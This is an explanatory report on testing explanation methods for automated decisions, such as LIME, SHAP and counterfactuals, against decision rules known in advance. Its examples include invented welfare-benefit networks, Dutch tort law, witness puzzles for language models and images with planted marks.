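# Testing explanations of automated decisions against known and expected reasons

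## What is tested when an explanation is tested

An automated decision system is a computer program that takes in data about a case and returns a decision, or a score that determines the decision. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, and other systems deal with welfare benefits, legal questions and medical diagnosis. Many are built with machine learning, in which a training procedure fits a mathematical function, the model, to past cases with known outcomes, so nobody writes down the decision rule. A large model can contain millions of adjustable numbers, and a refused applicant would learn nothing from reading them. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have therefore built methods that explain single decisions. These methods are programs too, and they have faults of their own, so researchers have published many studies testing them.

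A lender might train a model on several years of its own loans. The model takes an applicant's income, length of employment, existing debts and postcode, and returns a score. The lender grants the loan if the score clears a threshold. One applicant, who earns £30,000 a year, scores below the threshold and asks why she was refused. She could get four different kinds of answer.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. In the loan example of *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), a short employment history counts most towards the refusal, while an income of €75,000 is the strongest point in the applicant's favour. A highlight marks the part of a text or image said to support the decision, which suits cases that arrive as documents. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) covers highlights for cases before the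 European Court of Human Rights, where one long text may need several. Papers often call a highlight a "rationale", but this report uses the word in its other sense, the rule behind a decision.

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the input would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people subject to automated decisions. In their example, a lender refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have offered it at £45,000. In general, the explanation states that the system returned score $p$ because certain variables had the values $v_1, v_2, \dots$, and would have returned $p'$ if those values had been $v_1', v_2', \dots$ and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though Wachter et al. concede that the smallest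 change is not always the most helpful. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a 55-year-old who learns that the bank would have lent to her at 50. She cannot act on that, but she could cancel some credit cards.

The last kind is the self-explanation, in which a language model states the reasons for its own decision, without a separate program to explain it. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) treats such text as an unreliable guide to whether a model read its evidence correctly, because a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer) may not match the computation behind the answer.

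### How LIME and SHAP arrive at their numbers

Two attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, turn up again and again in the tests, so it is worth seeing what they calculate.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A model's overall rule may be hopelessly complicated, but close to one particular applicant a simple weighted sum may imitate it well enough. LIME first redescribes the case as a list of components that can be present or absent: words in a text, patches in an image, facts about a borrower. It then switches off a random selection of components, asks the model for its score on the altered case, and repeats this some thousands of times. Altered cases that stay close to the original get a large weight and distant ones a small weight. Finally it fits a linear model to the scores it has collected,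 and the coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the model, $g$ a candidate linear model from the class $G$, $z$ an altered case and $z'$ its list of present and absent components. The weight is $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, which shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original case $x$ grows. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity; in practice it caps the number of components in the explanation, so that a person can take it in.

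The user of the method has to choose $\sigma$, the cap, and a stand-in for an "absent" component. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues grey out the patch, but an income has no obvious equivalent. They point out that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation, although a poor fit on the sampled cases gives some warning.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of one form: a base value $\phi_0$ plus a contribution $\phi_i$ for each feature present. They then proved that a single choice of contributions meets three conditions. The contributions and the base value must add up to the model's actual output. A missing feature must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features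 are present, its contribution must not fall. The choice that survives is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is their name for applying it to predictions. For a set of features $F$,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

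Here $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are available, so the term in square brackets is what feature $i$ adds to the score of that group. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is the average gain from adding feature $i$ over all these orderings.

Suppose the lender's model looks at two things, a steady job and low debt, and raises the score by 4 only when both are present. Either one alone adds nothing. For the steady job there are two groups to consider. Joining the empty group has weight $\frac{0!\,1!}{2!}=\frac12$ and gains 0. Joining low debt has weight $\frac{1!\,0!}{2!}=\frac12$ and gains 4. So

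$$\phi_{\text{job}}=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 4=2$$

and low debt gets 2 by the same sum. The two contributions add up to 4, as they should.

A second model adds 2 for a steady job and 2 for low debt. An applicant with both again gets the attribution (2, 2), but an applicant with a steady job and heavy debts scores 0 under the first model and 2 under the second. The attribution for the applicant with both therefore does not show whether the model requires both conditions or rewards each one separately. This is a serious limit if the aim is to find out whether a model has learned a rule made of conditions.

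Calculating $v(S)$ also requires choosing values for the features outside $S$, because most models cannot run with missing inputs. Researchers call these values the reference input, or baseline. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the average prediction over cases that share the known features. To make the calculation feasible, they often assume that the features are independent of each other, though some, such as income and postcode, are not. The number of groups also makes the calculation difficult, since it doubles with each feature. Four features give 16 groups, and 64 give more than $10^{19}$. In practice SHAP uses estimates, and one popular version, Kernel SHAP, is the LIME regression with a particular choice of weights.

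Two attribution methods can also disagree when both are working as designed. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. When the inputs go from reference values of 0 to actual values of 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Shapley values credit each input with half of this rise. The authors' own method, integrated gradients, adds up the slope of the function along a straight line from the reference to the input, and it gives all the credit to the first input, which set the limit. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, apply this point to the whole field. They hold that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a ranking of features means little until one knows what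 those assumptions are.

### The rule that should decide, the rule that does, and the account of it

Suppose the lender's credit policy makes income the main consideration. That policy is the expected rationale, the rule or reasons that ought to decide a case. Someone sets it in advance by writing the rule, building the data or drawing on knowledge of the field. The learned rationale is the rule the trained model actually follows. The explanation is distinct from both, an account of the model's behaviour from a method that can get it wrong.

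The term "rationale" comes from research on AI and law. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) defines it as the knowledge structure that can justify a decision. A system can perform well without having learned the expected rationale. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, by the same researchers, describes networks that had not learned all the conditions for a welfare benefit but still judged fictional claims for it very accurately.

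Suppose the lender's model has learned from the historical data to rely heavily on postcode, and the lender doesn't know this. This matters because, as Górski warns, seemingly neutral data can stand in for race or gender. There are four possible cases, depending on whether a model relies on a factor such as postcode and whether the explanation names it.

| The model relies on | The explanation names | To the lender it looks | It is |
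|---|---|---|---|
| income | income | right | true |
| income | postcode | wrong | false |
| postcode | income | right | false |
| postcode | postcode | wrong | true |

The third row is especially troublesome because nobody at the lender has any reason to look further. In the second and fourth rows, the lender sees the same odd-looking explanation but needs to fix different things. In one, the model is sound and the lender should replace the explanation method, while in the other, the method works correctly and the lender should fix the model.

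Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created the case in the fourth row. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, first without explanations and then with LIME's. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf, but it was the classifier's actual reason. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) makes the same point with a radiology report. If a model has learned from biased training data to predict cancer from the name of the hospital, then a highlight on that name is a good one, and it warns the reader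 not to trust the prediction.

The wolf experiment works because the experimenters had rigged the classifier and so knew what it had learned. Outside such experiments, when an explanation looks odd, either the system or the explanation method may be at fault, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that a single visual inspection cannot show which. Sundararajan and colleagues found in 2017 that every empirical test they could think of mixed up these two sources of error. The tests also added a third, because altering the input may give the model something unlike anything in its training data. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation methods, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) warn that confusing faults in the model with faults in the explanation makes people lose trust in a model that works or, worse, gain trust in one that does not.

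When an explanation doesn't match the expected reasons, the expectation may arguably be wrong, rather than the model or the explanation method. The model may have found a good reason that the experts did not list, or it may use a feature indirectly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model may need age to correct the reading. A doctor would be puzzled to see age in the attribution, even though the model is sound and the method has correctly reported the model's use of age.

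Ground truth, an answer known independently of the explanation method, would settle these cases. But as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out, anyone who had the true explanation of a model would not need the method. Researchers get around this by setting up tests whose answer they already know, or by asking people for the answer. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes the two in its online catalogue of evaluation metrics. Ground truth from the way the data came about can test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, while human annotations test whether it agrees with human expectations. According to the catalogue, both comparisons assume that a model with accurate predictions has learned the intended rationale. That assumption fails for the postcode model and the welfare-benefit networks, so a test of this kind needs separate evidence about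 what the model learned before it can show that an explanation method is at fault.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

The literature uses three terms for the quality of an explanation, and conflating them has caused much confusion. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) did the most to distinguish them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the system did. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. In the table above, "is" concerns faithfulness and "looks" concerns plausibility.

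It is easy to get plausibility alone by training a text generator on explanations that people have written and attaching it to a model. The generator will produce fluent, sensible reasons, but nothing ties them to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

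They conclude that human judgement should be kept out of any test of faithfulness. People cannot see whether an explanation matches the model; if they could, they would not need the explanation. Labels people supply in advance are no better, because they record what the model should do. The lender's case supports this conclusion. If loan officers mark income as the correct reason and a researcher scores explanations against their marks, the false explanation in the third row gets full credit and the true one in the fourth gets none.

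A third property, usefulness, is how much an explanation improves its recipient's ability to do things such as predict, contest or correct decisions. A useful explanation need not be even roughly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model works.

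Explanations can also be faithful without being useful to people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reports a large experiment with people in which attribution methods helped in some scenarios but not in one about understanding a model's failures. Their faithfulness scores were about as good in that scenario as in the ones where they helped. The suggested reason is that an attribution map shows where in an image to look but not what to see there, so it adds little when the regions that matter look alike across classes.

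Faithfulness is still hard to define. Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition of a model's "reasoning process", and the formulas that researchers use instead each measure some consequence of faithfulness, such as how the output changes after deleting the supposedly important words. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation could be completely faithful, because an explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out and will disagree with the model on some inputs. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or kinds of input, rather than looking for a single counterexample to reject a method.

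### Three levels of evaluation

Tests also differ in how close they come to real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort them into three levels, and most later writers have kept this scheme or a similar one.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. It gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive kind of evaluation. For example, loan officers would review actual applications alongside the explanations, and the experimenter would count how many of the model's mistakes they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the results compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task.

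Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to get a different output.

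Functionally-grounded evaluation measures a formal proxy for an explanation's quality, such as how few features the explanation uses, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate when human experiments have already shown that the proxy tracks something people benefit from, when a method is still immature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

Researchers have mostly skipped human studies and used metrics that need no human subjects. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with such metrics, which they sorted into 41 groups. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability. Of these, 253 used terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 (0.7 per cent) reported a human study of some sort. A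 keyword search includes many papers that never set out to evaluate an explanation method, so the share among those that did must be higher. Even so, it seems unlikely that human experiments support most of the 41 groups.

The levels do not correspond one-to-one with the three qualities. Asking people which explanation they prefer is a human experiment, but it measures plausibility. Forward simulation is harder to classify. Being able to predict a model is useful, yet Jacovi and Goldberg list the task among existing tests of faithfulness, reasoning that an explanation which leads people to the wrong output has misrepresented the model.

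### Four positions on what an explanation must show

Much of the disagreement over tests is about what a good explanation has to show. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) ask part of this question in their title, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, and answer that it depends on the application.

The position behind Jacovi and Goldberg's account of faithfulness is that an explanation must show what the system computed, however foolish the computation. Haufe and colleagues hold that this is not enough for most purposes people have in mind, and that a feature marked as important must have a real relation to the outcome, which for a lender is whether borrowers repay. Górski asks for a legal justification in addition to the technical account. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes such a justification as saying why the decision is the "right" and "just" one. For Wachter and colleagues,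 an explanation should help the person who receives the decision to understand it, contest it, or get a different answer next time.

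## Decision rules known in advance

A researcher who writes a decision rule, generates cases from it and trains a model on them knows the expected rationale exactly and can compare the learned rationale with it. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, did this with a welfare benefit he invented. He wanted to know whether a neural network could learn to decide legal cases from past decisions alone, and whether someone who examined the network afterwards would find an acceptable rationale in it. Neural networks were attractive because they might work in areas of law where nobody had managed to spell out the rule. A real benefit from such an area would have made a worse test, because there would have been no known rule to compare the network's rationale with.

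### A benefit with six conditions

The benefit helps pensioners pay for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant must meet all six conditions.

| Condition | Features involved | Random applicants who fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Is of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men) | age, gender | 62% |
| Paid at least four of the last five yearly contributions | five yes/no features | 81% |
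| Is the patient's spouse | spouse | 50% |
| Is not absent from the UK | absent | 50% |
| Has capital of no more than £3,000 | capital | 70% |
| Lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond 50 miles if an out-patient | patient type, distance | 50% |

Steging and colleagues rebuilt the data in 2021 using ages and distances from 0 to 100 and capital from £0 to £10,000. The last column follows from these ranges.

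Some of these conditions are harder to learn than others. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues rank the spouse condition as the easiest, since it depends on a single yes or no. Age is harder because the threshold depends on gender. They expected distance to be the hardest because its effect depends on the patient type. Living near the hospital helps someone who visits an in-patient but rules out someone who visits an out-patient.

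Bench-Capon added 52 noise features to these 12, with random values that had no bearing on the benefit. He trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers of adjustable units between input and output), on 2,400 cases. Half of the applicants met every condition. The other 1,200 were divided into groups of 200, one for each condition. His program made each group fail its condition and filled in the remaining details at random. The networks classified 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of 2,000 new cases correctly.

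He then took applicants who met the other five conditions and varied only their age and gender. The networks with one and two hidden layers granted the benefit at almost any age. The three-layer network responded to age, but it started granting the benefit at far too young an age, and its age thresholds for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. It also had the lowest accuracy of the three. When he varied distance and patient type in the same way, all three networks granted the benefit every time.

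A network can score 99% while assuming that two of the six conditions are always met. If it applies the other four perfectly, it rejects all 800 applicants whom the program made fail one of those four. The remaining 400 fail on age or distance, but their other details are random, so most of them fail another condition too. Bench-Capon assumed an even chance of failure on each condition. The first of the four conditions then rules out 200 of the 400, the next 100, the next 50 and the last 25. That leaves 25 wrong decisions in 2,400, an accuracy of 98.95%.

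The even chance is a simplification, and the true accuracy is higher. Based on the table's percentages, only about 1.4% of random applicants meet all four conditions (0.19 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3). Fewer than 6 of the 400 would be misclassified, and the accuracy would be almost 99.8%. Learning the two missing conditions perfectly could add only about 0.2 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test is nearly useless for checking whether a network has learned them.

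### Test sets that isolate one condition

Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software and turned Bench-Capon's check into a general method. They compare it to unit testing, in which programmers test one component of a program at a time on inputs with known answers. The method has three steps:

1. Measure the system's accuracy on ordinary cases, and go on only if it is high enough.
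2. With the help of people who know the field, design dedicated test sets for chosen elements of the expected rationale.
3. Run the system on those sets, and compare its outputs with the correct ones.

A dedicated test set varies the features of one condition across their full range while keeping every other condition satisfied. For the age-gender set, Steging and colleagues combined 20 ages, in steps of five years, with both genders and made 1,000 cases of each combination, 40,000 in all. Every applicant meets the other conditions, such as being a spouse and having paid enough contributions, so the correct decision depends on age and gender alone. A network that has not learned the age condition therefore cannot rely on another failed condition to reject an ineligible applicant. The patient-distance set works the same way.

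They repeated the data generation, training and testing 50 times. The table gives the average accuracy of the one-layer network. In "single-failure" data, every refused applicant fails exactly one condition.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age-gender set | Patient-distance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
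| 2,400 single-failure cases | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.4% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 single-failure cases | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |
| None: refuse everyone | 50% | 50% | 57.5% | 50% |

The scores on the dedicated sets should be compared with the last row. Only 42.5% of the applicants in the age-gender set are old enough, so a program that refused everyone would score 57.5%. The first network did worse, at 52.14%. It tended to grant applications, and granting all of them would score 42.5%. If it accepted everyone of pensionable age, its score means that it refused about one in six of those who were too young. On patient type and distance, the score of 50.05% is what a network would get by giving the same answer every time. With 50,000 ordinary cases, the network beat the refuse-everyone score on age by less than three points, although its accuracy on ordinary cases had reached 99.8%, about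 what a network would score if it had learned four conditions perfectly.

The single-failure column suggests that the small-data network's errors went beyond age and distance. A system that never checked those two conditions but applied the other four perfectly would wrongly grant a third of the refusals and score 83.3%. The small-data network scored 72.39%, so it must have misapplied some of the other four too. Steging and colleagues built no dedicated sets for those four, and their results do not show which ones the network misapplied.

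Training on single-failure cases raised the dedicated scores by about 35 points with 2,400 cases. With 50,000, the network switched from refusing to granting at the right ages, 60 for women and 65 for men. Bench-Capon had seen a similar but smaller improvement, with the switch 15 years too early for both sexes. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly at both data sizes, so a developer who used it to choose between the networks would pick the one with the worse rule.

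The networks could represent the difficult conditions. When Steging and colleagues reduced the benefit to the age-gender and patient-distance conditions and removed the noise, the two-layer network trained on ordinary cases scored 99.88% and 98.14% on the two dedicated sets. In the full benefit, other failed conditions were nearly always enough to determine the answer in ordinary cases, so training on those cases did too little to teach the networks these two conditions.

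It is debatable whether real case files would have the same defect. Steging and colleagues regard the ordinary data as more realistic because the experimenter controls so little of it. Bench-Capon was inclined to disagree. He argued that people tend to claim a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, so real refused applicants might fail only one or two conditions, and narrowly, though he added that this assumes claimants understand the conditions. The question would be hard to settle from the files alone, since counting how many conditions each refused applicant failed requires already knowing the rule.

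### SHAP and LIME on the same networks

These networks are rare in having a learned rationale with a known defect, which a working explanation method ought to reveal. Steging and colleagues applied SHAP to 500 ordinary test cases per network and averaged each feature's impact. They also examined 120 individual LIME explanations, ten for each combination of network and training set, and found nothing that contradicted the SHAP results.

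For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP did well. Gender and patient type were missing from the 20 most important features, and distance ranked no higher than the noise, so anyone who knew the six conditions would have seen that something was wrong. It was also an achievement to pick out most of the relevant features from among 52 irrelevant ones.

For the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, SHAP gave high importance to patient type and distance, so every relevant feature now scored well except gender. A low score for gender is reasonable because gender changes the decision only for applicants aged 60 to 64. The chart looked like that of a sound network, even though this network scored 64.44% on patient-distance, where a constant answer scores 50%.

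A low SHAP score can also mislead. The network trained on 2,400 single-failure cases reached 86.4% on the dedicated set, which shows it had learned much of the age-gender condition, but SHAP still ranked gender low. A reader who concluded from this ranking that the network had missed the condition would have been largely wrong.

Did SHAP misreport the large-data network, or did it report correctly on something other than the rule? The distance condition is what logicians call an exclusive or: it holds when exactly one of two statements is true, here "the patient is an in-patient" and "the hospital is 50 miles away or more". Suppose for simplicity that each statement is true for half of all applicants, independently of the other, and that a network applies this one condition perfectly, returning 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal. With neither feature known, its average output is ½. Knowing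 only the patient type leaves the average at ½, because half of those applicants live on the right side of the line. The same is true of knowing only the distance. Both together fix the output. For an applicant who meets the condition, the Shapley values are therefore

$$\phi_{\text{type}}=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac14,\qquad \phi_{\text{distance}}=\tfrac14$$

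and for an applicant who fails it they are $-\tfrac14$ and $-\tfrac14$.

A network that has learned the condition in reverse pays only those who visit a distant in-patient or a nearby out-patient. The same calculation again gives each feature $\tfrac14$ when the network grants payment and $-\tfrac14$ when it refuses. A chart of average sizes is therefore identical for the two networks, although one scores 100% on the patient-distance set and the other scores 0%. The signs in a single explanation do not distinguish them either, because they only show whether the network granted or refused payment.

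Shapley values can be exactly right for both networks without showing which one has the correct rule. The large-data network fits this account. Its score on the patient-distance set had risen from 50.05% to 64.44%, so it was using the two features somehow, and a measure of how much each feature matters should reflect that. The SHAP values in the experiment may still have been inaccurate, because SHAP estimates Shapley values, and patient type and distance are not independent in this data, where every eligible applicant has a matching pair. But better estimates would not have exposed the defect. An applicant whose explanation names "distance" and "patient type" cannot tell from it whether she lives too near or too far, so she cannot notice that the network got the condition wrong.

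Bench-Capon had encountered a cruder form of the problem. He trained a network in reverse, from decision to features, and ranked the features by how far their values were from 0.5, the uninformative value. Two noise features, at 0.776 and 0.720, ranked above distance (0.56) and patient type (0.409). SHAP does better because it also tests each feature in combination with the others.

One remedy is to measure the combination directly. In the example above, subtracting the two features' separate effects from their joint effect gives $1-\tfrac12-\tfrac12+\tfrac12=\tfrac12$. The result would be zero for a network that adds up separate contributions. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested scores of this kind on rules planted in the input to seven language models that return probabilities for fixed answers, and found that the scale affects which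 rules the scores recover. When two cues each suffice for a decision, removing one may lower the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so their overlap barely affects the score. On the log-odds scale, which stretches out values close to 0 and 1, the same change is from 4.5 to 2.8. Switching to that scale made "either cue suffices" rules easier to recover and "both are necessary" rules harder. Someone who does not yet know the form of the rule has no obvious way to choose the scale.

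### Dutch tort law

The benefit is fictional, so Steging and colleagues also used real law, the articles of the Dutch civil code on when a person must repair the damage caused by a wrongful act. They expressed the articles as five conditions over ten yes/no features, which allow 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, enough to cover most of the possibilities several times over, were perfect or nearly so, though the researchers point out that a lookup table would then do just as well. Networks trained on 500 cases, covering about a third of the possibilities, still scored 98% to 99% on ordinary tests.

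The imputability condition requires that the act was the person's fault or that the person is responsible for it by law or common opinion. In 16 of the 128 cases in the set that tests this condition, none of these grounds applies. The three networks scored 91.22%, 94.38% and 91.45% on this set, against 87.5% for a program that always finds a duty to repair. The reason for these scores is probably the same as for the benefit. Only about four of the roughly 250 training cases without a duty would have failed on imputability alone.

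Steging and colleagues put the failure more strongly, reporting that the three-layer network's average output was 0.875 on the 16 cases where it should have been 0, and inferring that it decided 87.5% of them wrongly. That does not fit their own accuracy figures. Fourteen errors in 16 would mean an accuracy of 89.1% on the whole set, but the network's average was 91.45%, or about 11 errors. With that many errors, the average output could not have exceeded about 0.84, even if every correct answer had been as close to the borderline as possible. The figure 0.875 is exactly 14/16, so it may come from a single run instead of the 50 that they averaged. It is safer to rely on the accuracies, which imply that the networks wrongly decided roughly 45% to 70% of the non-imputable cases, depending on the network, and so had learned something about imputability, though badly.

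### The price of knowing the rule

The main objection to this kind of test is that it requires knowing the rule in advance. If an authority can write down all six conditions, it can program them and has no use for a neural network. Steging, Renooij and Verheij accept this in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, where they say that the structured rule behind their data would beat their networks on accuracy, rationale and explainability. Bench-Capon also saw that the need for prior knowledge removed much of the appeal of neural networks, which was to save experts the work of analysing the field.

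However, partial knowledge of the rules may be enough. A lender that cannot state its whole credit policy may still be certain that nobody under 18 may borrow. It can take applications that its model approved, change only the age to below 18, and count how many the model still approves. The lender can test this condition without knowing all the others because it takes the original approvals as evidence that the other conditions were met. Like the full method, this test will not reveal a condition that nobody thought of. Bench-Capon could see that two conditions were missing only because he had written all six.

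The objection matters less for testing explanation methods, since nobody intends to use the network. The main question is whether results from small networks and artificial cases apply to larger models and real cases. The one-layer network had 12 hidden units, and large models might learn such conditions more readily or fail in other ways. The exclusive-or argument does not depend on network size, so that part of the result should hold for any model whose rule combines features in this way.

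Other learners besides neural networks also had trouble with the benefit. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law* describes earlier attempts on the same data. One program produced readable, highly accurate rules that omitted the contributions condition, and another handled that condition only after an expert had explained six wrongly decided cases to it. Readable rules at least let a person who knows the benefit spot the missing condition without an explanation method or a dedicated test set.

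In their work on imperfect data, Steging and colleagues also generated cases from legal experts' model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. The model has 32 yes/no factors grouped under five issues, and the court finds a violation only if all five issues are present. They measured success with a correlation coefficient that runs from −100 to 100, where 0 is guessing. With 5,000 clean training cases, the network scored 99.49 on ordinary cases, but 93.09 and 94.94 on the test sets dedicated to the two most complex issues. This gap is far smaller than for the welfare benefit, which suggests that the benefit was a hard case. A fourth step, retraining on single-failure cases, raised the two scores to 98.34 and 99.08.

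The advantage of retraining was largest when training cases were few, which is common in law. It persisted when facts were missing, and on the dedicated sets it mostly lasted until about 40% of the recorded facts were wrong. However, these cases were generated, and their factors were already extracted. In a real judgment, someone must first decide which factors are present, and experts often disagree.

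### From small networks to language models

In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) moved on to models that read text. They generate puzzles about witnesses. For example, Alice says that the train is late, Bob says that Alice is lying, and the model must decide whether to believe that the train is late. The puzzle states the rule, which is to believe witnesses unless there is testimony that they are lying. A program can generate chains of accusations of any length, and the correct answer follows from formal logic.

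The tasks keep two useful parts of the earlier work, generated cases and a known rule, but drop the dedicated test set. Steging and colleagues score the answers and leave the reasoning behind them for later research. In the simplest puzzles, where each witness accuses the one before, the answer is "yes" for an odd number of witnesses and "no" for an even number. OpenAI's o1-preview solved all 75 that it received, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to the odd-even pattern. Counting witnesses is a valid shortcut in these puzzles, so the scores cannot distinguish a model that counts from one that follows the accusations. The shortcut fails once several witnesses accuse the same person.

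In the branching puzzles, where several witnesses may accuse the first one, always answering "no" would be correct in 91.15% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the six models that attempted the full set, got 86.81% right. These models are now long out of date. Steging and colleagues expected newer ones to solve the tasks, so they made the difficulty adjustable.

Changing the order of the statements, which should make no difference, gave the most informative result. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the branching puzzles from 51.77% to 75.41%. The model's written answers suggest that it tended to accept whichever statement came first, which in the original order was the claim in dispute. This experiment resembles a dedicated test because it varies one thing and reveals a rule that the model should not be following.

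Researchers working on decision models have since applied the single-failure idea more directly. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes training data made by having a language model edit the facts of a case so that one condition changes while the rule and the other conditions stay fixed. In *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used pairs of cases that differ in one condition to train a language model that scores possible actions. In one pair, the policy is to release a payment unless the request is past the deadline, and only the date of the request changes. The model decided both cases correctly in 30% of 150 new pairs before this training and in 98.7% after it.

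The gain on synthetic pairs did not appear on real rules. Rajput and colleagues tested the model on 36 short questions about insurance, policies and contracts written by people, and it chose the right action in half of them both before and after the training. With so few questions, the test could have missed a modest improvement, but the model did not improve nearly as much as it had on synthetic pairs.

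Rajput and colleagues also identify a weakness in their own test. Each pair changes the facts but keeps the rule, so a model could pass by learning how exceptions usually work in such texts, without using the rule it was given. Keeping the facts and changing only the rule, so that the correct action changes, would test for this. They had not yet run that experiment.

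## Models made to rely on a known feature

The welfare-benefit networks did not need two of the six conditions because the other four nearly always determined the outcome. To be certain that a model uses a particular feature, an experimenter has to make everything else in the data too unreliable to account for the model's accuracy. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this with ordinary photographs and texts.

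One example is a network that looks for cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre. The centre's images contain far more cancers and have a small timestamp in one corner. The network could do well by using the timestamp, or it could learn the medical signs and ignore the timestamp. We can't tell from its accuracy which it did, so we don't know whether a correct explanation would highlight the timestamp.

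### Flipping labels and planting a mark

The experimenter starts with images that have no timestamps and goes through their labels, keeping each one with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. The experimenter then adds a mark that depends on the new label. Suppose there are 1,000 X-rays, half of them showing cancer, that $r$ is 0.7, and that every image with a positive new label gets a timestamp. On average this produces four groups:

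| X-ray shows | New label | Timestamp | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancer | positive | yes | 350 |
| cancer | negative | no | 150 |
| no cancer | positive | yes | 150 |
| no cancer | negative | no | 350 |

A model that recognises cancer perfectly but ignores the timestamp agrees with the new label on 700 images. No model that ignores the timestamp can do better, because the labels to flip were chosen at random and nothing in the original X-ray shows which ones they were. In general, the limit is $\max(r, 1-r)$. The second term applies when $r$ is below 0.5. If $r$ were 0.3, most labels would be wrong, and a model that learned to give the opposite of the true answer would score 70%. A model that reads the timestamp can get all 1,000 right. Since a model that ignores it cannot exceed 70% here, one that scores 95% must be using it.

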